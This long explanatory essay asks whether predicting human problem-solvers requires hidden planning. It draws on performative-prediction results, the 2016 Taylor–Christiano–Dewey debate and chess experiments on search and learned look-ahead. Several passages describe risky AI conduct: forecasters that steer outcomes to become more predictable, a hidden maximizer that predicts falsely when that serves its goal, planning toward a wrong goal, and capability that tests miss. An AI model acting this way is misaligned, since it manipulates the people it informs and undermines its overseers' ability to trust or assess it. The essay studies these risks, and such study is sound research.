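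A café with a screen provides a simpler case. The screen displays the probability that a regular customer will order coffee instead of tea. If it shows 60%, the customer orders coffee 60% of the time, as before. If it shows 90%, the customer takes this as a suggestion and orders coffee 90% of the time. Both forecasts are accurate once the screen has shown them, but they don't get the same log loss:

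| Forecast of coffee | Average loss on live orders | Average loss on past orders |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.67 nats | 0.67 nats |
| 90% | 0.33 nats | 0.98 nats |

A learner that tries both forecasts on live orders and keeps the one with the lower loss will settle on 90%. The loss is lower because that forecast makes the customer more predictable, so a customer who followed suggestions to drink tea would do just as well.

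Training on past orders gives no such gain. The customer chose coffee in 60% of those orders, and a forecast of 90% can't change that, so it only increases the loss.

The forecast with the best score on live events may not be accurate. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 60% when the forecast is 50%, and rises by 0.3 percentage points for each point the forecast rises. The only accurate forecast is about 64%. But under squared error the best-scoring forecast is 75%, even though the true chance of heads is then 67.5%. The more extreme forecast makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the expected error slightly more than the forecast's inaccuracy increases it.

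Strictly proper scoring rules, such as the log score used to train language models, do not solve this. Under these rules, only an honest forecast gets the best expected score, provided that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved that every such rule fails in some cases where forecasts do affect the outcome, and that under fairly mild conditions the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest. When there are only two outcomes and the forecaster's influence is limited, a specially designed rule can make the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to honest. This is impossible with more than two outcomes, and a language model's forecast covers many thousands of possible tokens.

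Honesty would not be enough anyway. In an example from the same paper, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the forecast. Their reactions would make a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% accurate. The expected log loss is 0.67 nats for the 60% forecast and 0.33 for each of the others, so minimizing it gives the AI no reason to choose 10% over 90%.

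Developers can avoid rewarding influence by retraining in rounds. They deploy a model, record what happens, train the next model on those records as if they were fixed, and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this process settles on a forecast that is accurate for the world it creates, if the loss function is well behaved and the forecasts' influence is weak enough. With stronger influence, the starting point can decide the result. In the bank example, retraining from any forecast above 60% leads towards a 90% chance of a run, and from any forecast below 60% towards a 10% chance, even though no round rewards causing a run. Something similar may happen with language models, because developers gather new web text after people have read and used what earlier models wrote.

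The AI safety researcher Abram Demski explored the problem in a 2019 story about the Predict-O-Matic, a machine that answers questions about the future and may cause its answers to come true. John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that such a machine would not look for self-fulfilling predictions by default. It would treat itself like any other object in the world, and it couldn't know its own answer before working it out. Lukas Finnveden replied that if the machine's predictions affected the data used to score it, training would favor a version that found self-fulfilling answers, because those answers come true. He agreed that a machine trained only on data it couldn't affect, and then left unchanged, probably wouldn't do this.

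*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes a test for whether a model favors futures that are easy to predict. Researchers tell the model that they will try to do whatever it answers, and ask which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. They then ask again, but tell it that they will ignore the answer. If the model prefers simple experiments only in the first case, that would suggest it does favor such futures.

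Demski replied to Maxwell that a self-fulfilling prediction can arise without anyone searching for one. He described a person who often asks the predictor what they are going to do, and often does what it predicts. The person's habits become more regular, the predictor learns the new habits, and its next predictions make them more regular still. Together, the person and the predictor carry out an optimization without either having it as a goal. Demski added that a predictor able to foresee this drift would immediately predict behavior closer to its end point, so some of the optimization would happen inside the predictor's computation.

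## The 2016 objection that predicting a problem-solver requires solving problems

Three years before Demski's story, AI safety researchers argued over whether a predictor of people has to do some optimizing of its own, even when nobody acts on its forecasts. The argument took place in the comments on *Notes from a conversation on act-based and goal-directed systems*, a forum post by Jessica Taylor, lead author on MIRI's 2016 agenda. Christiano calls a system "act-based" if it chooses each action by what its user would do or approve of, as imitators do. The post probably appeared between MIRI's February 2016 newsletter, which does not list it, and the 5 March newsletter, which lists it as new.

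In *User:IssaRice/AI safety/Possibility of act-based agents*, Rice quotes a passage, apparently from the post, which claims that anything that can predict a system containing consequentialists, such as a person in a room, must be using "some kind of consequentialist machinery" internally. Taylor added in notes that developers would therefore probably have to understand consequentialist reasoning before they could build the predictor. Daniel Dewey, who describes himself in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* as leading technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, saw no reason to believe this. He pointed out that people expect to build predictors of many kinds of system without first understanding each kind, and questioned why consequentialists should be different.

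Christiano and Taylor each answered by reconstructing the argument. Christiano set out what he took to be Yudkowsky's reasoning, and Taylor paraphrased Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, so the thread gives Yudkowsky's and Soares's views at second hand.

### From choosing thoughts to a hidden planner

Suppose someone asks a person for the two prime numbers whose product is 8,051. The person divides it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes. One of the factors must be below the square root of 8,051, which is a little under 90, so there are at most 24 primes to try. The 23rd, 83, divides it exactly, and the person answers "83 × 97".

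A machine could predict that answer by running a physical simulation of the person's brain and reading off what the simulated person says. In Taylor's paraphrase, Soares set this aside because it would take far too much computation for any real prediction engine. The predictor therefore needs a shortcut, and the one Soares considered was to work out what the person is trying to achieve and then use the predictor's own planning ability to pursue the same goal. Here, the predictor would recognize that the person wants prime factors and then find them itself.

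Taylor then argued more fully that people working on a hard question recognize roughly what kind it is, choose a strategy, follow it for a while, and use the result to choose their next thought. Even the factoring involves such choices, since the person tries only primes and knows to stop at 90. A predictor with limited hardware has to choose its own thoughts too. If it splits the problem into unhelpful pieces, it will use up its computing power without getting closer to the person's answer. Taylor concluded that to predict the person well, it must choose its thoughts at least as competently as the person does.

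The predictor need not reason the way the person does. It might rewrite 8,051 as 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. It would then have the person's answer after one step instead of 23 divisions. Taylor found this alarming because a system that plans competently but in an unfamiliar way is hard for people to understand.

Christiano concluded that developers who deliberately build consequentialist reasoning into a predictor face the same dangers as anyone building a general AI. His own earlier suggestion of a built-in planning algorithm would be an example. If developers leave the reasoning out and training still finds a good predictor by brute force, the predictor probably contains that reasoning anyway, and nobody knows how it works. A safety proposal that needs "just" a predictor may therefore not simplify the problem. A critic quoted by Rice similarly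 worried that talk of an AI modeling humans sweeps the unsolved issues "under the rug".

### How much thinking the argument needs

Training does reward a predictor for factoring. A network that can't factor, but has learned what such answers look like, could rule out 2 and 5 from the last digit of 8,051 and spread its probability evenly over the other 22 primes below 90. Its penalty would be ln 22, or about 3.1 nats, compared with almost zero for a network that finds the factors. If the person never makes a mistake, all 3.1 nats are divergence.

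But a network can produce the factors without searching for them if there are few enough answers to memorize, as with the 231 products of two two-digit primes. For ten-digit primes there are about 8 × 10^16 products, far too many to store, so a network that predicted their factors would have to compute them.

How long the person thinks also matters. Taylor thought the argument was clear for somebody who works on a question for two weeks but less clear for somebody who takes a minute, because shallow pattern recognition might be enough to predict a minute's thought. Christiano did not know which prediction problems require consequentialist reasoning either. He recalled a suggestion by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that developers can directly train a network to do anything a person can do in 100 milliseconds. Nobody in the thread could say at what point between 100 milliseconds and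 two weeks of human thought a predictor would have to start planning.

Taylor accepted that most prediction is less demanding. A very good weather predictor might have to decide what to compute, such as whether to simulate the clouds over an important region, but one with only primitive planning can still do a decent job. She didn't expect primitive planning to be enough to predict a person doing new research for more than an hour.

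### Where the commenters disagreed

Christiano called the argument "mostly right" and thought many machine learning researchers would agree with its substance, if not its vocabulary. He doubted anyone could train a simple model to solve every problem a person can solve. But a simple model might learn to control other computational machinery, as in a neural Turing machine, a network that can read from and write to a separate memory. Its behavior would then be consequentialist in the sense that training had shaped it to achieve a result.

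Christiano disagreed with MIRI about what researchers should do about the problem. MIRI wanted a better theory of good reasoning, including decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Christiano replied that an act-based system can start with a mistaken decision theory and end up with a better one, because it defers to people who can correct it. He also complained that Yudkowsky had not seriously considered systems that use reinforcement learning to learn how to think. In his view, safety researchers should first try to solve the problems of existing techniques, which are concrete enough to work on and matter most if advanced AI arrives soon. He conceded that MIRI's approach had one advantage, because if designers don't understand effective decision-making, systems whose reasoning they understand will tend to lose out to those whose reasoning they don't.

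Dewey questioned an earlier step in the argument. He expected useful predictors of people to be approximate models of how people think, and it seemed to him that a model much simpler than his brain could roughly predict most of his behavior. He argued that a machine wouldn't need hand-made planning faculties to predict planners, just as it doesn't need hand-made weather faculties to predict weather. Human brains are neural networks, and they learn to plan.

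Taylor had asked Soares about a similar comparison, with computer vision. Soares thought vision was easier because it doesn't require a long chain of thought, so a network with a fixed number of layers can do it, and because people do it with something like a neural network. He also thought planning towards the wrong goal was much more dangerous than misidentifying an object. That last point is about how bad a failure would be, and is no reason to think that a network can't learn to plan.

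Taylor eventually agreed with Dewey that a network could learn to plan because planning improves its predictions, without anyone understanding how planning works. This undercuts the claim in her notes that developers must understand consequentialist reasoning before they can build such a predictor. Developers have since built language models that predict human writing very well, without a theory of planning to guide them. But Dewey's point does not rule out a hidden planner, because learning to plan "like anything else" is how a planner that nobody understands would get into the network.

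### Good at planning, poor at reading the goal

That left the question of whether developers need to understand planning to build a *safe* predictor. Dewey asked whether "safe" meant anything more than "accurate". Taylor answered that a very accurate predictor will be safe, but a fairly accurate one may not be. Her example was a system that is very good at planning towards goals but mediocre at working out a person's goal. It might predict well throughout training but occasionally produce a competent plan for the wrong goal when in use.

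The factoring example shows how this might happen. Suppose every number in the records is the product of exactly two primes. A network might learn the person's goal of breaking each number into primes, or it might learn to find any two whole numbers greater than 1 that give the right product. Both goals lead to the same answers on these records, and so to the same loss. If asked about 8,052, however, the person would write 2 × 2 × 3 × 11 × 61, while a network with the second goal might write 66 × 122. That product is correct, and the network's answers on the records would not have revealed that it had the wrong goal.

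A reply in the thread suggests that training can correct errors of this kind. A model that reasons badly probably has a close relative that reasons and predicts better, and training will switch to it once some examples distinguish the two. A few numbers like 8,052 in the records would fix the factoring network. However, those examples have to turn up before the network does something harmful, and a plan that takes two weeks to work out offers few chances to check. The thread also raised the possibility that a predictor might plan with the wrong decision theory. One commenter dismissed this as a "really mild failure mode", arguing that developers who could not cope with it would have no hope against failures that were actually malignant.

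Taylor mentioned a malignant case, in which a maximizer inside the network predicts correctly except when a wrong prediction advances its goal. She was not fully convinced by the overall argument and wrote that she was trying to state it as strongly as possible. Her statement that a very accurate predictor is safe also assumes that the person it predicts is safe to imitate and that it stays accurate in rare situations.

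### When the person shows the working

So far the predictor has had to produce the result of somebody's thinking all at once. Suppose instead the records include the person's written working. One line reads "8,051 ÷ 7 = 1,150, remainder 1". The next tries 11 and gets a remainder of 10, and the one after that tries 13 and gets 4. To predict the next line, a network only has to guess that the next trial divisor is the next prime and do one division, without knowing the factors in advance. At the 23rd line, dividing by 83 leaves no remainder, and the network can copy the answer from the page.

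If a program uses this network to imitate the person, the whole process is still a search for the factors of 8,051. But the search takes place in text that anybody can read, check or interrupt, and it uses the person's own method.

The records already show which thoughts the person chose to think. This weakens the inference that, because the person made those choices, the predictor must make them for itself. The network has to learn only what a person tends to do after seeing a particular remainder. That step takes a moment's thought, and a two-week investigation becomes a long series of such steps. The text also serves as the memory that a neural Turing machine would keep separately.

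Taylor's comments contain an earlier form of this reply. She described Christiano's idea of internal approval-direction as an attempt to supervise a system's intermediate steps so that its planning looks more like planning that people understand. Recorded working supervises intermediate steps in a similar way, since every line gives the network a right answer for that step.

Written working reduces how much hidden search a predictor needs, but it does not limit how much the predictor does or guarantee that the network follows the written steps internally. A network that found 90² − 7² at the outset could still write out all 23 divisions, because the person would, and it would have the same loss as a network that worked through them.

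The larger difficulty is that people never write down much of their thinking. Someone quick with numbers might look at 8,051 for a while before writing "90² − 7²" as the first step in factoring it. Nothing earlier on the page leads to that line, so a network that predicts it has to find that difference of squares too. Published mathematics is full of such lines, because authors usually leave out the days they spent on ideas that didn't work. The 2016 argument applies fully to these gaps, even when the surrounding text is easy to predict.

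### Text that is harder to predict than to write

By 2023, language models trained on a large share of the internet had made the question practical. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argued that their training task is harder than being a person. He imagined a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever wrote the line "8,051, 83, 97" may have picked two primes and multiplied them. The network receives 8,051 first and has to factor it, a problem the writer never faced, so matching the writer's competence is not enough.

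Yudkowsky's other example is a hash function, which turns text into a short string of characters and is designed to be practically impossible to reverse. Anyone can write a hash followed by the text that produced it, by choosing the text first and then running the function. To predict the text from the hash, a network would have to reverse the function.

He contrasted this with the training Arthur gets in Christiano's 2015 game, where a network only has to produce samples that pass for real ones. Such a network can pick a plaintext first and then hash it, as a person would, without breaking any code. So this part of the objection applies to training by prediction, not to every way of copying people. It also exposes a weakness in sampling from a predictor one piece at a time. A model that writes a list of hashes this way produces each hash before its plaintext, and the two won't match unless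 it has already chosen the plaintext internally.

Human mistakes also make prediction harder. Suppose that one time in 50, the person factoring 8,051 miscalculates at 83, moves on to 89 and declares the number prime. The best forecast of the final answer is then 98% for "83 × 97" and 2% for "prime". A network needs both the correct factors and some knowledge of how the person slips to make that forecast. Yudkowsky compared such a system to an actress who performs somebody's errors without being equally prone to them. If he is right, a model that makes human-looking mistakes may be more capable than it appears.

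People also take hours or days over texts that a network must predict as it goes along. Yudkowsky guessed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, had about 200 sequential steps of computation to predict each token. A person might spend an hour writing the verses of a rap battle, while the loss function rewards a network for anticipating them on the spot. The network must also predict results in scientific papers that researchers had to run experiments to learn. Yudkowsky quoted Sutskever's view that learning to predict text means learning to predict the processes of which the text is a shadow.

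He also argued that a network that predicts people need not work like a person, just as somebody who predicts how a flint will chip does not do it by behaving like a flint. Since the network's task is different from a person's and harder, he would be surprised if it ended up thinking as people do. If he is right, that removes one reason to find imitation reassuring, the assumption that a machine that writes like a person also reaches its conclusions like one.

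### What a hard task shows about the network

Several readers objected that *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* uses facts about the training task to defend a claim about what trained systems are. Yudkowsky himself wrote that GPT will obviously not factor products of large primes. One critic added that the lowest possible loss is weak evidence of the loss a particular system will reach, which depends more on its design and limited computing power.

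The same critic questioned whether "harder than being a human" is a meaningful comparison, because it holds the two tasks to different standards. Predicting the signals from a human retina well enough to get through an ordinary day is much easier than predicting the next word on the internet almost perfectly. Another reviewer noted that being a human has no ceiling at human intelligence either, because more intelligent people do better at it.

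Defenders read the post as making the narrower claim that predicting text keeps rewarding greater ability after a system reaches human level, so the human origin of the data does not cap what a predictor can learn. One of them remarked that practically every task is like this, including chess and calculating the digits of pi, and Yudkowsky confirmed that this was what he meant. That claim is correct. Any network that can factor 8,051 can gain the 3.1 nats, whether or not the person who wrote the line could factor it. But the claim only describes what training rewards, and a network could earn that reward with a memorized table, an algebraic shortcut or a search.

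*Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that the model that best predicts the data is likely to be a consequentialist, not just a lookup table, because consequentialist reasoning, unlike a collection of rules of thumb, works across many kinds of problem. A commenter replied that the post's examples imagine an advanced agent trapped in a box and told to make its predictions match reality, whereas developers make predictors by fitting a model to past observations and extrapolating.

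The factoring example supports part of each position. As the numbers grow, a general procedure works better than a lookup table, so training tends to favour a predictor that searches. But trial division is a general procedure, and it works only on the number it is given and stops when it finds a factor. Open-ended maximization has no such stopping point, so showing that predictors must search would not by itself show that they maximize anything without limit. The risk is greater when the person being predicted pursues broad goals over a long period, because predicting them might require equally broad planning.

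*Context dependent consequentialism*, a dialogue on the Alignment Forum, discusses systems that fall between a lookup table and a general planner. One participant suggests that a trained system may have learned to combine habits of thought into consequentialist behavior within a certain domain. Such a system would not consider getting control of more computer chips if that never came up in its training data. Jeremy Gillen replied by describing a spectrum of algorithms, from memorizing plans to working them out on the fly. A single network could be at different points on this spectrum for different tasks, recalling that 8,051 is 83 × 97 but searching for a good move in chess. Researchers can measure how much search a prediction takes in chess.

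## Tests in chess of whether predicting human moves takes search

Chess players look ahead before they move, and strong players do it better than weak ones. The website Lichess has records of over a billion games, including every move and both players' ratings. Researchers can train a network on those games and measure how often it predicts the move a person played, then add a search program to the same network and measure again. If predicting a problem-solver takes problem-solving, as critics argued in 2016, search should improve the predictions, and it should help most with the players who search most.

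### Ordinary search made the predictions worse

A chess player's rating rises with wins and falls with losses. The average rating on Lichess in 2020 was about 1,525. A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 91%, counting a draw as half a win.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, trained nine networks called Maia, one for each band of 100 rating points from 1,100 to 1,999. Each network learned from 12 million games between people in its band. It receives the current position and the 12 moves that led to it, and outputs a probability for every possible next move. The researchers checked whether the move rated most likely was the one the person had played, in about 500,000 positions per band. They left out the openings, which players often know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

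Each Maia network was most accurate on players rated close to those it had learned from, matching between 50.8% and 52.9% of their moves. Stockfish, the leading chess program at the time, never matched more than about 41%. Leela Chess Zero, a program that learned by playing against itself, reached 46%. Limiting how far Stockfish could look ahead made it weaker but didn't make it play more like a human, because every version still predicted strong players better than weak ones.

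The researchers also tried giving Maia a short search of its own. Accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, and a longer search made no difference, so they left search out. (A successor, *Maia-2* (2024), is a single unified model.)

This shows that one kind of search predicts people badly, but not that the 2016 argument is wrong. A search for winning moves finds many that a person would miss. In 2019 David Krueger imagined a network that learns how a person plans but not the limits of that planning. Maia with ordinary search was roughly such a system, and in chess, at least, the fault showed up immediately as lower accuracy.

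### Search that stays close to the person

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) got the opposite result with three of the same Maia networks in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations over many passes, using 50 passes per move in these experiments.

Each pass starts from the current position. At every position along the way, the program follows the move with the highest value of

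Q(a) + c · τ(a) · √N / (N(a) + 1)

Here τ(a) is the probability Maia gives to move a, N(a) is the number of times the program has tried that move from this position, and N is the total for all moves. Q(a) is the average result the program has found for the move so far, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The program may therefore try a move either because it has turned out well or because a person would probably play it, and the constant c sets the balance between the two.

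A pass stops when it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The network estimates who will win from that position, which it learned to do from the results of human games, and the program includes the estimate in the average for each move on the path. After the last pass, the program gives each move a probability in proportion to how often it tried that move from the position where the search began.

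The program needs a provisional value of Q for any move it has never tried. Jacob and colleagues used the average of the moves already tried from the same position, and they note that other programs handle this differently and often don't document it. Their search also differed from Maia's in length, so the two papers don't show which setting reversed the result.

An earlier proof by Grill and colleagues explains why this procedure stays close to the person. Its final probabilities, π, approximately maximize

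Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ KL(τ‖π)

This resembles the objective for reward training with a penalty, but with the two distributions in the divergence reversed. The penalty's strength, λ, is about c/√N, or c/7 after 50 passes. With the same c, 5,000 passes would reduce λ to about c/70, so a longer search departs further from the person's play unless somebody raises c.

Suppose Maia gives one move a probability of 60% and another 40%, but the search rates the second move 0.2 higher on the scale from −1 to 1. With c = 10, the second move's probability rises only to 43%. With c = 2, it rises to 57%, making the second move the predicted one, and with c = 0.5 it rises to 82%.

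Jacob and colleagues tested several values of c on games by chess players in three rating bands and, using their own network, on professional Go games. The table shows how often the person played the move predicted as most likely.

| Players predicted | No search | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1,100–1,199 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated 1,500–1,599 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 50.1% |
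| Chess, rated 1,900–1,999 | 53.2% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

Search that stayed close to Maia improved the predictions in every group, though for the weakest players the gain was barely larger than the margin of error. The gain grew with the players' rating, and predictions for stronger players were most accurate with a smaller c, which gives the search more influence. With c = 0.5, the search moved too far from Maia, and the predictions were worse than with no search.

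Search also helped more when players had more time to think. For players in the 1,900 band, it added 0.8 percentage points in three-minute games, 1.7 in ten-minute games, and 2.2, give or take about half a point, in games of 15 minutes plus 15 seconds per move. This fits Jessica Taylor's suspicion in 2016 that a predictor could predict a minute of human thought without planning, but not two weeks of it. But the experiment covers only the short end of that range.

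Search also improved the whole distribution of predicted moves. For the 1,900 band, the average log loss fell from 1.440 to 1.418. Adding search can't change the entropy of the players' moves, so the entire drop of 0.022 nats is a drop in divergence. This is small for one move, but over 40 moves it adds up to 0.88 nats, which makes the sequence of moves a person played about 2.4 times as likely under the model.

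The effect on playing strength was much larger. With c = 2, the version with search predicted people better than Maia alone and scored 88% against it. Without search, the network trained on the 1,900 band plays hundreds of points below that level, so imitating good players more accurately meant playing better. But accuracy in predicting moves is a poor guide to strength. With c = 0.5, the program predicted people slightly worse than Maia alone and scored 94% against it.

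Search doesn't always improve prediction. In Diplomacy, a board game where up to seven players move simultaneously, Jacob and colleagues found that a similar method played much better than pure imitation but was only as good at predicting people. A more recent project, *Matilda* (2026), guides a search with a fixed network trained on human play.

### Searching for as long as a person would think

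People think harder about some moves than others. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) presents Allie, a chess program designed to reflect this. Its 355-million-parameter network learned from 91 million blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes for the whole game. Given the moves so far and both players' ratings, the network predicts the next move, how many seconds the person will spend on it, and who will win.

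The program then searches in proportion to the predicted thinking time, averaging 50 passes per move. The predicted times had a correlation of about 0.7 with the real times. Several versions of Allie, along with Maia, played 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. The three versions in the table were meant to play at their opponents' level.

| Version of Allie | Human moves predicted | Average gap from opponents' rating | Strength against players rated about 2,500 |
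|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 55.7% | 127 points | 2,136 |
| Equal search on every move | 55.9% | 80 points | 2,318 |
| Search in proportion to thinking time | 55.9% | 49 points | 2,528 |

Across players of all ratings, search raised Allie's accuracy at predicting human moves by only 0.2 percentage points. But without search, Allie played more than 350 rating points below its strongest opponents, and with adaptive search it played level with them. Always playing the most likely move had made some small chess models stronger than the players they learned from. For Allie, it raised the rating against these opponents only to 2,260.

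Accuracy and strength can differ in this way because a single blunder can lose a game in which every other move was right. Without search, Allie sometimes gave away pieces in ways that strong players don't. A predictor's average score is therefore a poor measure of how well it does in the few positions where a person's careful thought decided the result. The 2016 argument applies most strongly to those positions.

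The search-free Allie also predicted people's moves better than Maia did, with 55.7% accuracy against 51.6% on the same test. This gain of about 4 points is far larger than any gain from adding search to either program. It may be because Allie takes the whole game as input and has more training data. A better network may also do internally some of what a search program would do. Accuracy figures can't distinguish these explanations.

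### Strong play without a search program

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (first titled *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of a search program's ability a network can learn just by predicting the program's results. They took positions from 10 million human games and discarded the moves people had chosen. Stockfish then spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in every position to estimate the chance of winning after it, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict these estimates.

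The program uses the network to evaluate every legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. This is technically a search, but it goes only one move deep. Any information about later moves has to come from the network, which passes each position through a fixed series of 16 layers.

The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, and to solve one it had to find the whole sequence of winning moves. It could not have memorized most of the answers, because only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in its training data. Among smaller networks with equal numbers of parameters, one with 2 layers solved 55% of a smaller set of puzzles and one with 16 layers solved 81%, but one with 32 layers did no better than that.

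On Lichess the largest network earned a blitz rating of 2,895 against people but only 2,299 against other programs. The researchers suggest several reasons for the gap, including that programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely and that people resign lost games while programs play on. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) says such networks reach "master" strength because the evidence for "grandmaster" is too weak. The network also remained well behind Stockfish, the program it had learned from, which scored 2,713 against other programs with the same 50 milliseconds per move.

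The network's training data gave every forced checkmate the same value, 100%, whether it took three moves or ten. The network also assesses each position separately, so in completely winning positions the program could start one winning plan, switch to another on the next move, and sometimes fail to win. Ruoss and colleagues had to add a rule that uses Stockfish in such positions. So a system can choose very good moves one at a time without a plan that lasts from one move to the next.

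These results show that a network can approximate the output of a search on positions it has never seen, but they don't show how. The network may have learned a very large collection of patterns, such as the shape of a knight attacking two pieces at once, or it may work through future moves in its layers. Running a network without a separate search program isn't evidence that the network hasn't learned to search.

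### Finding future moves inside Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the internal workings of Leela Chess Zero's move-choosing network, run without its usual search program. The network has 109 million parameters in 15 layers and keeps a separate list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. Researchers can therefore study what information it stores about a particular square and where in the network it uses that information.

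In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. The network receives only the starting position. If it looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its first move, even though no piece lands there until the third. (The paper counts each player's turn as one move.)

The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a smaller version of Leela did not, since these were most likely to need look-ahead. They made a slightly altered copy of each position, chosen so that the change strongly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the smaller version's. They ran Leela on the original position, and partway through they replaced the activations for a single square with those from the altered position. A large drop in the probability of the correct move would show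 that Leela's choice depended on the information stored at that square.

Replacing the tenth-layer activations for the square of the third move lowered the probability of the correct first move, on average by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 13%. The most harmful replacement on any of the 61 squares with no special role in the puzzle had a smaller effect, on average equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

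The researchers next traced how information moves between squares, which is the job of the network's attention heads. One head in the twelfth layer often carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first, where the network uses it to choose its move. The researchers set the weight of that one connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million such weights. In more than 10% of puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18% in the probability the network gave the correct move. Setting the other 4,095 weights in the same head to zero did less damage.

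Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces, so a "knight head" connects squares a knight's move apart. If the third move was a rook move, the researchers stopped the rook heads from passing on information from the square where the rook would land. This hid the move's consequences but not the move itself. In 60% of the puzzles they tested this way, the effect was at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

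Finally, the researchers trained a probe, a small separate program that reads the network's activations, to predict the destination of the third move. It was correct 92% of the time. The same kind of probe was correct only 15% of the time on a copy of Leela with random parameters, so the probe was not computing the moves itself. The earlier interventions had shown that Leela uses this information, which a probe alone cannot establish.

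Jenner and colleagues called this look-ahead rather than search because they had followed only one line of play in each puzzle, and search requires comparing several. They also did not work out the full algorithm, and they chose positions where look-ahead was especially likely.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that Leela's look-ahead resembles search in some ways. In 609 puzzles with two promising lines of play, altering the squares that mattered to one line often made Leela choose the other, as we would expect if the network compares them. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh was close to the limit of what a probe could detect. The mechanisms depended heavily on the type of position. For example, one attention head mattered most when the opponent immediately captured the piece that had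 just moved, but it mattered much less in other puzzles. This looks more like a set of specialized procedures than one general search, which would put Leela closer to the middle of Jeremy Gillen's spectrum between memorizing plans and working them out on the fly.

### How a predictor came to look ahead

Leela usually learns from games against itself, but Jenner and colleagues note that the network they studied learned to choose moves by copying the results of searches by an earlier version. For each position, training compared the network's probabilities with the share of visits that the search had given to each move, using the same kind of loss as a language model. The network was therefore trained to predict a search program instead of a person, and its look-ahead may not come from being rewarded for winning.

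A network trained only to match a search program's choices learned to look ahead, although nobody had programmed it to. This is the closest thing in chess to a demonstration of the 2016 argument. But a search program plans much more thoroughly than a person does. Its visit counts also show how it rated each move it tried, while a human game shows only the move the player chose. Look-ahead may therefore be less useful to a network trained on people, and harder for it to learn.

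Learned look-ahead doesn't necessarily determine what a network does, either. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same network would choose if it stopped after each layer. The network often chose the right move at an intermediate layer but a wrong one at the end. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", almost half of which ended in checkmate.

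When the researchers repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on the forgotten puzzles, they found that the network still looked ahead. It represented the winning continuation, and that information still raised the probability of the correct move. But the last layers increasingly favored safe moves, and 87% of the solutions to these puzzles involved a sacrifice. In 97% of cases, the part of the network that estimates who will win rated the position after the correct move higher than the one after the move the network chose. When the researchers adjusted the activations to weaken the preference for safety, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

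The training target can't explain the mistakes, because it would have put almost all its weight on the correct move. The same training process produced both the look-ahead and a habit that sometimes overrides it. This counts against the simplest account of a hidden planner, in which a single search inside the predictor controls everything it does. It also means a network may be able to solve problems it appears to fail, so testing only its answers can underestimate what it can do.

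### A language model that learned from people's games

Leela receives the board as input, while a language model receives only text. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a language model only to predict the next character in written records of real games, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Probes could still read the positions of the pieces from its activations, and editing this internal representation of the board changed the model's play accordingly.

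The model also learned to estimate the players' skill, which helps with prediction because beginners and experts often play different moves in the same position. Karvonen isolated the direction in the activations that corresponded to skill and added it to the model as it played, which increased its win rate by up to 2.6 times. The model could evidently play better than it did when it was only predicting moves. This supports Yudkowsky's comparison with an actress, though the model's ability was still limited.

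In these experiments, the networks found to look ahead had learned from a search program. Karvonen's model learned from people, but the evidence from it shows only that it tracks the current position and the players' skill, not that it looks ahead. So it remains open whether Maia or Allie considers future moves internally, even though adding external search improves their predictions of strong players.

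### A goal that everybody knows

The rules of chess define what counts as winning, and nearly all players want to win. Maia and Allie both learned from the results of games as well as the moves, which gave the added search the right goal. The experiments therefore can't test for the failure that Taylor described in 2016, in which a predictor plans well but has a slightly wrong model of what the person wants. A search among chess moves also can't produce a plan for getting more computing power or stopping somebody from ending the game, because no legal move does either.

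Having a known goal also made the experiments easier to interpret. Every puzzle has one best move, so when Leela found a checkmate and then played a quieter move, Sandmann and colleagues could be sure this was a mistake. Suppose instead that a network trained to predict a company director internally represents a bold plan and then recommends a cautious one. That decision has no known best answer, so researchers would find it much harder to tell whether the network had dropped the director's plan by mistake, correctly predicted the director's caution, or followed some other goal.

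## Looking ahead inside language models

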